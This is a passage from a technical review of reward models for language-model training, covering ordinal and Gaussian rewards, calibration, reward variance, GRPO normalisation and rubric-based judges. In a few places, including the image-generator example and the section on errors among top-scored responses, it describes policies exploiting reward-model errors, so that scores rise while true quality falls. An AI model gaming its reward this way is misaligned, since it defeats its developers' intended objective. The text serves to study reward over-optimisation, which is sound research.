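Finally, they used the reward models to train small Qwen policies by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, ArmoRM's scores for the policy's responses stopped rising halfway through training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the regularised one. In another, with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 2.6% before training to 9.0% with regularisation and 8.4% without. The 0.6-point difference is within sampling error for 805 prompts. The difference in length is much clearer, with responses averaging 1,337 characters with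 the regularised model and 2,180 with the plain one. This again suggests that regularisation mainly weakened a preference for length and style.

### Predicting a probability for every grade

A reward model can also output a probability for each grade instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains Qwen2.5 models to grade responses from 1 to 9, using the probability the model assigns to each digit as the probability of that grade. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response's grade is higher than the rejected one's, assuming the two grades are independent.

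Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while the rejected one has equal chances of a 6 and a 4. A 7 always beats the rejected grade, and a 5 does half the time, so the probability that the chosen response scores higher is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Moving probability to a higher grade for the chosen response never increases the loss, so training pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. This encourages spread while keeping scores bounded. The loss also counts a tie as a failure, which discourages the model from giving two equally good responses the same grade.

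Preference pairs alone don't determine what a grade of 7 means. The second version of the method therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put good responses in grades 7 to 9, normal ones in 4 to 6 and bad ones in 1 to 3.

With the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the plain Bradley-Terry loss lowered benchmark accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1%. Adding quality labels hardly changed the average over four benchmarks, from 74.2% to 73.9%. However, the expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for the original Qwen model to 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% after adding the labels.

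The calibration test groups the grades into good, normal and bad, the categories the second version learned directly, so some improvement was likely. The test doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model. The accuracies reported beside it, 81.0% without quality labels and 90.9% with them, conflict with the main RewardBench results of 91.3% and 88.9%. The accuracies beside the test may measure whether the model chose the right category, not the right response in a pair.

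The same paper has some of the most direct evidence on how reliable trained reward models' highest and lowest scores are. Its test set has 500 role-playing prompts, each with five to ten responses labelled good, normal or bad. The table shows how often the highest-scored response was good, how often it was not bad, and how often the lowest-scored response was bad. The models were trained on role-play and general data. The weighted baseline gives strong preferences more weight.

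| Model | Pairs in order | Top is good | Top is not bad | Bottom is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 25.5% | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% | 54.3% | 86.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% | 87.2% |
| Ordinal | 74.4% | 54.1% | 56.1% | 87.8% |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 89.9% |

The ordinal model picked a good response more often than the weighted Bradley-Terry model, although it ordered fewer pairs correctly. A model can therefore discriminate better at the extremes without having higher pairwise accuracy. The differences are modest, however. Each figure for the top response has a sampling error of about two points, and the ordinal model led by only 0.1 points when both models were trained on role-play alone.

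Even the best model's top choice was bad for 41% of prompts. Some prompts may have had no better response, since more than two-thirds of all responses were bad. When the top choice wasn't good, it was nearly always bad rather than normal.

In another test, experts selected 100 clearly good responses and 100 clearly bad ones. Adding quality labels moved most good responses into the 7 to 9 range and most bad ones into the 1 to 3 range. This separation makes a fixed threshold easier to choose, but it doesn't show that the model can identify the best of the good responses.

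### Mean grade or likeliest grade

To rank responses, a developer has to reduce each distribution over grades to one number. Suppose one response has a 15% chance of a 6, 45% of a 7 and 40% of an 8, and another has chances of 40%, 45% and 15% for the same grades. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the mean grades are 7.25 and 6.75.

Using the most likely grade instead of the mean lowered the ordinal model's accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5%, mostly because it created ties. Prompted judges showed the same effect in the video study described earlier. A developer can use the mean with any judge whose digit probabilities are available, without labels or retraining.

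Using the mean as the score improves the ordering of responses more reliably than it improves the spread of scores. A response can have a mean of 9, the top grade, only if the model puts all the probability on 9, so responses with uncertain grades get scores closer to the middle. The probability of a high grade can work better than the mean for finding excellent responses. Suppose one response has equal chances of a 9 and a 3, and another is certain to be a 7. The second has the higher mean, but only the first could be excellent. If the probabilities are calibrated, flagging the responses most likely to deserve an 8 or a 9 finds more responses of that quality, on average, than flagging the same number by mean grade.

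### Grades from users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) trains on individual responses instead of pairs. The responses come from real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified the user's next message after each response as rejecting it, correcting an error, engaging positively or expressing satisfaction. These categories became grades 1 to 4 for about 186,000 responses.

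The model estimates three probabilities, that the grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its loss is the sum of the ordinary binary classification losses for the three. The score is 1 plus the sum of the three probabilities, which equals the mean grade. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7. Learning the probabilities doesn't require assuming that the steps between grades are equally large, but averaging the grades does.

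The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 86.0% on RewardBench, well below the 93.1% of a Skywork model of the same size. The two were about equal on human preferences in the PPE benchmark, at 62.5% and 62.2%. On RM-Bench, WildReward scored higher on both normal pairs (78.4% to 74.2%) and hard pairs (69.7% to 49.3%).

Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of 2.76% for WildReward on RM-Bench's normal pairs, against 8.81% for ArmoRM. They measured WildReward's error after Platt scaling fitted on half of the pairs, so it shows that accuracy rose regularly with the score gap, but not that the raw scores were calibrated. Accuracy rose to 87% on the pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half of the total.

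Training on absolute grades should also make scores comparable between prompts. To test this, the team took 948 responses and measured how often a response with positive feedback outscored one with negative feedback, even when the two answered different prompts. WildReward did clearly better than the models trained on pairs. However, the test labels came from the same kind of automatic classification as the training labels, which gave WildReward an advantage.

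### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement or uncertainty about its quality. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Two responses can then have very different mean rewards and still divide raters, which a Bradley-Terry model can represent only by shrinking the gap.

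The added flexibility makes the spread of the scores arbitrary. Mean scores of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 imply a 76% preference for the first response, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that preference pairs can't distinguish between such cases. It adds two labels per response, which record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one.

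Two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has a 97.7% chance of exceeding the first and an 84.1% chance of exceeding the second. The thresholds are then 2 and 1 standard deviations below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 3.

These labels, which Fang and colleagues call anchors, come from another reward model or a prompted judge rather than from people. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B trained on MultiPref, with anchors from a DeepSeek judge. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

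| Model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE human preference accuracy | PPE human preference Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Gaussian with anchors | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |

Anchors improved the Gaussian model on both benchmarks, but on human preferences it was still slightly worse than a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. With another dataset, HelpSteer3, the anchored model beat that baseline on human preferences, by 61.4% to 60.9%, and its Brier score was 0.246, compared with 0.267 for the baseline. These Brier scores are close to or worse than the score for always predicting 50%.

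The larger gain on RewardBench may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from better modeling of uncertainty. The anchor labels show which responses a much stronger system rated as good, information the Bradley-Terry baselines didn't have. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model the same labels.

Fang and colleagues also used the standard deviation to choose among several responses, ranking them by r + zs, where r is the mean score and s is the standard deviation, so a negative z penalises uncertain responses. Responses chosen with lower values of z had higher average scores from a separate, larger reward model. If the means were accurate, ranking by the mean alone would give the highest average. The result suggests that the model overrates the responses it is least sure about, an error that has a greater effect when the highest-scored response is chosen.

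## What wider rewards do to policy training

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the responses' scores, but policy training also uses the gaps between them. In the usual approach, policy gradient, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

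Suppose a policy can give only two responses. It gives the better one with probability p = σ(θ), and that response scores d higher than the other. The average reward rises with θ at a rate of p(1 − p)d, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)d². Both are small if the scores are close together or if the policy rarely gives the better response. If d is 1, raising p from 10% to 50% takes about 13 units of training time. It takes about 133 units if d is 0.1, and about 108 if d is 1 but p starts at 1%. In this idealised setting, multiplying all scores by ten makes training ten times faster, exactly as a tenfold larger learning rate would.

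### A lower bound on training time

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Noam Razin and colleagues, proves that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time t needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by γ satisfies

t ≥ C / V^(1/3), where C = min( 1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β)) ) / (8L²J²).

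Here β is the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty, L is the maximum response length in tokens, and J is the greatest sensitivity of the network's outputs to its parameters during training. If nothing else changes, cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. The bound is useful for this dependence on V, but it is probably far too loose to predict actual training times, since 8L² alone is about 2.1 million for responses of up to 512 tokens.

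The proof first bounds the gradient by splitting the responses into those whose rewards lie within a distance c of the average and those further away. The nearby responses have small advantages, so their contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant responses have a total probability of at most V/c², where V is the reward variance, so their contribution is at most proportional to V/c². Choosing c proportional to V^(1/3) makes both bounds proportional to V^(1/3).

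The gradient is small at the start, but training could still speed up if the variance grew quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the variance grows at a rate of at most 24L²J²V^(4/3), so a low variance stays low for a time proportional to V^(−1/3). The policy's parameters barely move during that time, so the policy can't improve much on any measure, and the bound therefore covers the true reward as well as the reward model's.

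The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the policy computes token probabilities with a softmax, and that training uses exact gradients instead of estimates from a few samples and takes infinitesimally small steps. Under these assumptions, low variance guarantees slow training, but training can also be slow when variance is high.

Accuracy alone can't show how well a reward model will train a policy. A reward model can order every pair correctly but give almost equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, so that training takes arbitrarily long. Another can put one excellent response first and order all other pairs wrongly, yet train the policy quickly because that response scores far above the rest. Razin and colleagues prove both results for simplified policies that have a separate parameter for each response. In best-of-n selection, by contrast, no reward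 model does better than a perfectly accurate one.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives one response a 1 and every other response a −1, the variance is 1 for a policy that produces the favoured response half the time. For a policy that produces it once in 10,000 samples, the variance is 0.0004.

### Accuracy and variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback prompts with several reward models. They used ArmoRM in place of human preference, both to label the pairs used to train the reward models and to provide the true reward when evaluating the policies.

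Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 for half of the prompts, which nearly removes the gaps between those scores but preserves the order of the responses to each prompt. The table also includes the unaltered ArmoRM. "Own responses" means accuracy on pairs written by the starting policy, and "other responses" means accuracy on UltraFeedback's original pairs.

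| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, own responses | Accuracy, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, half squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training with ArmoRM's own scores. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with variance, −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.507 with accuracy on other responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy, with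 accuracy measured on both kinds of response, was 0.940.

The imperfect models lost their advantage with longer training. Their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is a sign of over-optimisation. The more accurate models also typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy.

Six models are too few to estimate these correlations well. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.834 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so either could explain the faster gains. Only the squeezed model separates the two, and it is artificial because it gives the policy almost nothing to learn on half of the prompts. The average of variance and accuracy is also a rough measure, since changing the units of the reward would change how the models rank on it.

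Razin and colleagues scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then scaled each model's scores to have a variance of 1 over all 5,000 responses. ArmoRM's reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that about a quarter of the variation in its scores was within prompts and the rest was between them. Their training method, RLOO, subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel. A pairwise reward model with large arbitrary offsets between prompts could have a low variance on this measure even if it separates responses to the same prompt well.

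### Repeats and public reward models

The link with the true reward was weaker when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives Pearson correlations after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance plus accuracy and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
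| Pythia-1B, scaled by spread within prompts | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different model as true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance correlates with the training reward, the score that the policy was trained to raise, partly because of scale. If a policy's responses improve by one standard deviation within each prompt, the normalised reward rises by 0.79 for a reward model with a variance of 0.63, but by only 0.33 for one with a variance of 0.111. The true reward is the better test because its scale is the same in every run of an experiment. It correlates positively with variance in all five experiments, but strongly only for the largest policy.

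Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on policies from the Pythia and Llama families. These are the results for Pythia-1B.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, own responses | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
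| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the largest gain in training reward, but the smallest gain in true reward. It also had the highest variance for all six policies trained with RLOO, and never produced the highest true reward. Low accuracy is a likely reason, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's responses, but the one with lower variance produced the larger gain in true reward.

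Multiplying every reward by a constant is the simplest way to raise variance, but it did not alter the trends in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues point out that when variance is low, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from a few samples, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too. They also used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the multiplication mostly cancels out, though it still weakens the Kullback-Leibler penalty relative to the reward. They suggest training reward models with a larger margin instead, but did not test this.

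The experiments in this work show that neither accuracy nor variance is sufficient (the evidence on variance is RM-Gemma-2B). They don't establish that variance matters more than accuracy in general, although *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the idea to DPO, cites the work for that claim.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, removes the scale of the rewards altogether. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates

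advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Replacing every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive, changes the mean to a times the old mean plus b and multiplies the standard deviation by a. Both a and b cancel in the advantages, which therefore don't change, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves. *SetGRPO* (2026) applied four such transformations to fixed groups of responses and confirmed that they produced no systematic change in the training coefficients.

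Linear regression, mean-and-variance matching and temperature scaling therefore have no effect on GRPO when applied to a finished reward model. Platt scaling, quantile matching and isotonic regression can affect it, because they change some gaps between rewards more than others or create ties. Stretching all rewards uniformly also doesn't change the balance between the reward and the Kullback-Leibler penalty, because GRPO applies the penalty separately from the normalised advantages.

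GRPO normalises each prompt separately, so it would also undo most of the squeezing in Razin and colleagues' artificial model. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 0.001 leaves its advantages almost the same. They change only because developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With groups of two, the higher-scoring response always gets the same positive advantage and the other gets its negative, whatever the size of the gap between their rewards.

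Scale still matters when developers add several rewards before normalising, because stretching one reward can change which response has the highest total. *MO-GRPO* prevents this by normalising each reward separately before adding them.

When the reward model is noisy, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where rewards differ mostly because of noise. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.1 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both. Noise then makes up 90% of the variance on the first prompt and 8% on the second. The second prompt's advantages would be about 3.3 times as large without the division, but the division makes both prompts count equally, even though most of what the policy learns from the first is noise.

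*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4o, from 57.0% to 61.2%, and the length-adjusted rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. In two further comparisons that also rewarded diverse responses, removing it raised the win rate by 3.2 and 8.7 points. The division made little difference in mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong and the rewards contained no such noise.

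The same problem affects image generators. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) gives examples in which two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, score different images for the same prompt almost identically. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these scores, which is so small that tiny and possibly meaningless differences become full-sized advantages. The paper argues that the generator then exploits these differences, so its scores keep rising while image quality falls. Score compression can therefore do harm under GRPO even though it no longer slows training.

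Normalisation also can't make up for good responses that the policy rarely writes. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the plain gradient in the two-response example is 25 times as large for a prompt that the policy solves half the time as for one that it solves 1% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to 5. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), for large groups, and ignoring GRPO's limit on the size of each update, this division is equivalent to maximising 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. In practice groups are small, and at a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. All rewards in such a group are equal, so there is nothing to normalise. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, removes the division.

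### Raising the variance of each group

Yang, Gu and colleagues, in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, apply Razin and colleagues' theorem to GRPO. Their method, called GRPOVI, replaces the rewards r_i of a group with new rewards z_i chosen to

maximise Σ p_i z_i², with m ≤ z_i ≤ M and Σ p_i z_i = Σ p_i r_i,

without reversing the order of any two responses. The numbers m and M are the lowest and highest rewards allowed, and p_i is the probability that the starting policy gives response i, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to one. The average stays fixed, so maximising the average square also maximises the variance.

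The solution has at most three distinct values. Some of the best responses get M, some of the worst get m, and any others share one value in between. If two groups of responses had different values strictly between m and M, raising the higher value and lowering the other could increase the variance without changing the average, so the solution would not be optimal.

Suppose rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and four equally weighted responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. GRPOVI changes the rewards to 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The average stays at 0.6, and the variance rises from 0.075 to 0.18.

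| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Original advantage in GRPO | 1.10 | 0.73 | −0.37 | −1.46 | 1 |
| GRPOVI reward | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 |
| GRPOVI advantage | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.47 | −1.41 | 1 |

The two best responses are now tied, so training no longer favours the best one over the second best. GRPO still divides by the standard deviation after the adjustment, which cancels the increase in variance and leaves the advantages with a variance of 1, as before. The adjustment therefore changes only their relative sizes, which strengthens the push towards the second-best response and weakens the push towards the best.

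Unequal weights can create more ties. The algorithm as written uses the probability of the whole response. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as the other, so one response in a group may have nearly all the weight. If that response is the worst of the four above, the new rewards are about 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. If it is the best, they are about 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. The ties then depend on both the reward model's scores and which response was most likely under the starting policy.

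Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment increases the variance over all possible responses. The increase may be tiny, because only the sampled responses' rewards change in their proof, and a handful of long responses usually has a negligible share of the policy's total probability. Razin and colleagues' theorem also gives only a minimum training time. Raising the variance lowers that minimum but doesn't guarantee faster training.

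The experimental results are nevertheless positive. Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia policy on UltraFeedback with two reward models, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. They used eight responses per prompt, ran each method four times, and again treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. With both reward models, GRPOVI reached a higher true reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. The adjustment adds almost no computing time.

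Since the normalisation cancels the extra variance, the gain probably has another cause. Small differences among good responses may be mostly noise, so tying them would remove a misleading signal. If a reward model orders its best responses correctly, tying them would instead discard useful information. The experiments can't separate this explanation from others because they compare GRPOVI only with ordinary GRPO. A useful control would replace the rewards with three arbitrary levels, such as the top, middle and bottom thirds of each group. The team also trained for only one pass over the prompts, which is too short to test whether GRPOVI's true reward would later level off or fall, as it did for some high-variance models in the earlier study.

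Yang and colleagues suggest that their three-valued rewards help explain why simple rules that label answers good, neutral or bad worked well for DeepSeek-R1. These rules give widely separated rewards, but they also check answers directly, so R1's success is weak evidence that coarse rewards from a learned model would work. GRPOVI lacks independent replications.

### Choosing prompts or criteria by variance

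A developer can also raise reward variance without changing any scores, by training on prompts where it is already high. *MMR1* (2025) does this for models that reason about text and images. It proves that, under plain policy gradient, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, with constants that depend on the model. This lower bound complements Razin and colleagues' result that training is slow when variance is low.

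*p1* (2026) found a similar pattern when training a model to write better system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The reward came from checking answers, not from a learned reward model. Across ten questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the gain in training reward rose linearly with the variance between system prompts. Training on a single question with enough variance produced a gain, while training on the AIME 24 dataset produced none.

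The variance in that result excludes variation due to chance. Even with the same system prompt, a model answers a question correctly on some attempts and not on others, so the average scores of two equally good system prompts will differ by chance. The paper estimates this chance variance and subtracts it from the total. Users of reward models need a similar correction, because a reward model that scores responses almost at random can have high reward variance. Selecting prompts by total variance would then favour those that the reward model judges least accurately.

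Combining several criteria into one score tends to reduce variance. If two criteria each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.75 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.5 when they are uncorrelated. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves a general version of this result and cites Razin and colleagues' work as a reason it matters. But averaging also cancels independent errors, so the narrower average may still be the better signal, and GRPO would restore its scale. Averaging can even help when one reward model gives every response the same score. If another has a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.25, so the policy can still learn.

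### Likely but mediocre responses

Some of the same Princeton researchers later found that the effect of a wider gap depends on which responses it separates. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses where probability moves during training. In its simplest case, the pressure to make a response more likely is the response's current probability times its advantage.

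Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%, and all other responses have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. The pressure towards a response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the excellent response and 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre one, about 12 times as much. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first. Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such responses for an arbitrarily long time.

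Lowering the mediocre response's reward to 0 removes this attraction. The reward is then wrong, but the policy may reach the excellent response sooner than with the correct reward. Raising the mediocre response's reward to 1 strengthens the attraction, making the pressure towards that response 30 times as strong as the pressure towards the excellent one. GRPOVI can have this effect when it ties the best responses at the top. A map that widens the gap between good and excellent responses should help more than one that only separates good from bad, provided the reward model can identify which responses are excellent.

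Other errors do little harm. A response that scores below the average usually doesn't gain probability, so exactly how low its reward is matters little unless it is in fact the best response. Shang and colleagues therefore modified pairwise accuracy to give harmful mistakes more weight. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies, the modified measures usually predicted a policy's quality after training better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

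Wrong rewards for rare responses also have little effect at first, because the policy seldom writes them. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee of this weakens as training goes on. For the guarantee to keep the effect below a fixed size over longer training, the wrongly scored responses must be exponentially rarer at the start.

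## Errors among the highest-scored responses

Longer training moves a policy closer to the optimum of its objective, where high scores count far more than low ones. That optimum, given earlier, weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the Kullback-Leibler penalty. With β = 1, the multiplier is about 20 for a response that scores 3 and 1 for a response that scores 0. Overrating each response by one point would add about 34.5 to the first multiplier and 1.7 to the second.

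Doubling every reward, which is equivalent to halving β, therefore magnifies errors along with real differences.

### Three responses with the top two swapped

Suppose a policy starts with equal chances of giving an excellent, a decent and a poor response, which people rate 5, 3 and 1. A reward model scores them 2, 3 and 0, reversing the top two. The table shows the optimal policy for β = 1 after multiplying all the scores by a constant. The last column gives the average human rating when the policy is optimized for another reward model, which scores the responses 3, 0 and 2, reversing the bottom two.

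| Scores multiplied by | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Average rating | Average rating, bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 55% | 12% | 3.42 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 26% | 71% | 4% | 3.45 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 0.2% | 3.23 | 4.52 |

When the top two responses are swapped, doubling the scores reduces the poor response's probability to almost zero, but it also moves probability from the excellent response to the decent one, and the average rating falls below its original 3.45. No rescaling of the swapped scores raises the average above 3.47. Correcting the order, so that the excellent response scores 3, the decent one 2 and the poor one 0, would raise it to 4.34. When the bottom two are swapped instead, doubling the scores raises the average from 3.89 to 4.52.

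### Models that are wrong only at the top or the bottom

*Chasing the Tail* turns this into a general theory. It measures a response's true quality as the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats, so quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model may scramble the order, but its rewards must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every such model then produces the same drift from the starting policy at a given β. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is

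∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ( β(e^(1/β) − 1) ),

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u.

The paper uses this formula to simulate reward models that reverse the order of only the best or only the worst responses. The table shows the formula applied to three such models.

| β | Drift (KL) | All correct | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed | Top tenth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
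| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

When the order of the top half is reversed, the win rate rises to about 0.63 and then falls back towards 0.5 as the penalty weakens, while the reward keeps rising, which is over-optimisation. Reversing the bottom half has little effect. *Chasing the Tail* also finds that a model which orders only the top 10% correctly soon approaches the best possible win rate as drift grows, and that one which orders the top 40% correctly comes close to it at any drift.

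The top responses are those the reward model scores highest, because the formula weights responses by reward and not by true quality. If the order of the top tenth is reversed, the win rate still approaches 0.9 as the penalty shrinks towards zero, since all the responses involved are good. But if the worst 1% of responses got the highest rewards, the win rate at β = 0.02 would be only 0.60. Keeping bad responses out of the top therefore matters more than ordering the good ones. Strong optimisation makes this harder. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains that it pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

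The theory leaves out some real errors. It assumes that equally good responses get equal rewards, which excludes errors such as a preference for longer responses. It also holds the spread of the rewards fixed, so it compares different orderings but not different amounts of spread.

### Grading criteria drawn from excellent responses

Excellent responses are rare in the starting policy's output, so *Chasing the Tail* takes them from stronger models and uses them to improve a prompted judge. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3, and GPT-4.1-mini checks each response against the list. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

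GPT-4.1 refines a list of criteria by reading two responses and adding or rewriting criteria to capture how the responses differ. In the repeated version, the two responses from a pool that score highest on the current list become the next pair.

One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two responses correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both get 18 points out of 20, so no function of that score could separate them. The refined list also has criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for the other nerves the clot may affect, and the responses now get 25 and 22 points out of 27.

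The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on five versions of the criteria. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and diverse pairs from 16 strong models. The accuracy columns show how often the criteria agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong or weak responses. The win rates, also judged by GPT-4.1, are against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

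| Criteria | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

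Compared with one good pair, one great pair gave lower accuracy on weak responses but higher accuracy on strong ones, and it produced the better policy. Refinement with four diverse pairs also delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs, policies trained this way maintained their performance until late in training, whereas those trained on the initial criteria or on one pair peaked early and then declined quickly.

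The accuracies on strong pairs are below 50% because ties count as errors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer lists that leave fewer ties, and the study doesn't separate this from better ordering. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, which was deliberate but may have inflated the win rates. The HealthBench gains are stronger evidence because experts wrote that benchmark's criteria.

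Trained reward models benefited less from excellent examples. The team trained Bradley-Terry models on health prompts, again with GPT-4.1's preferences as labels.

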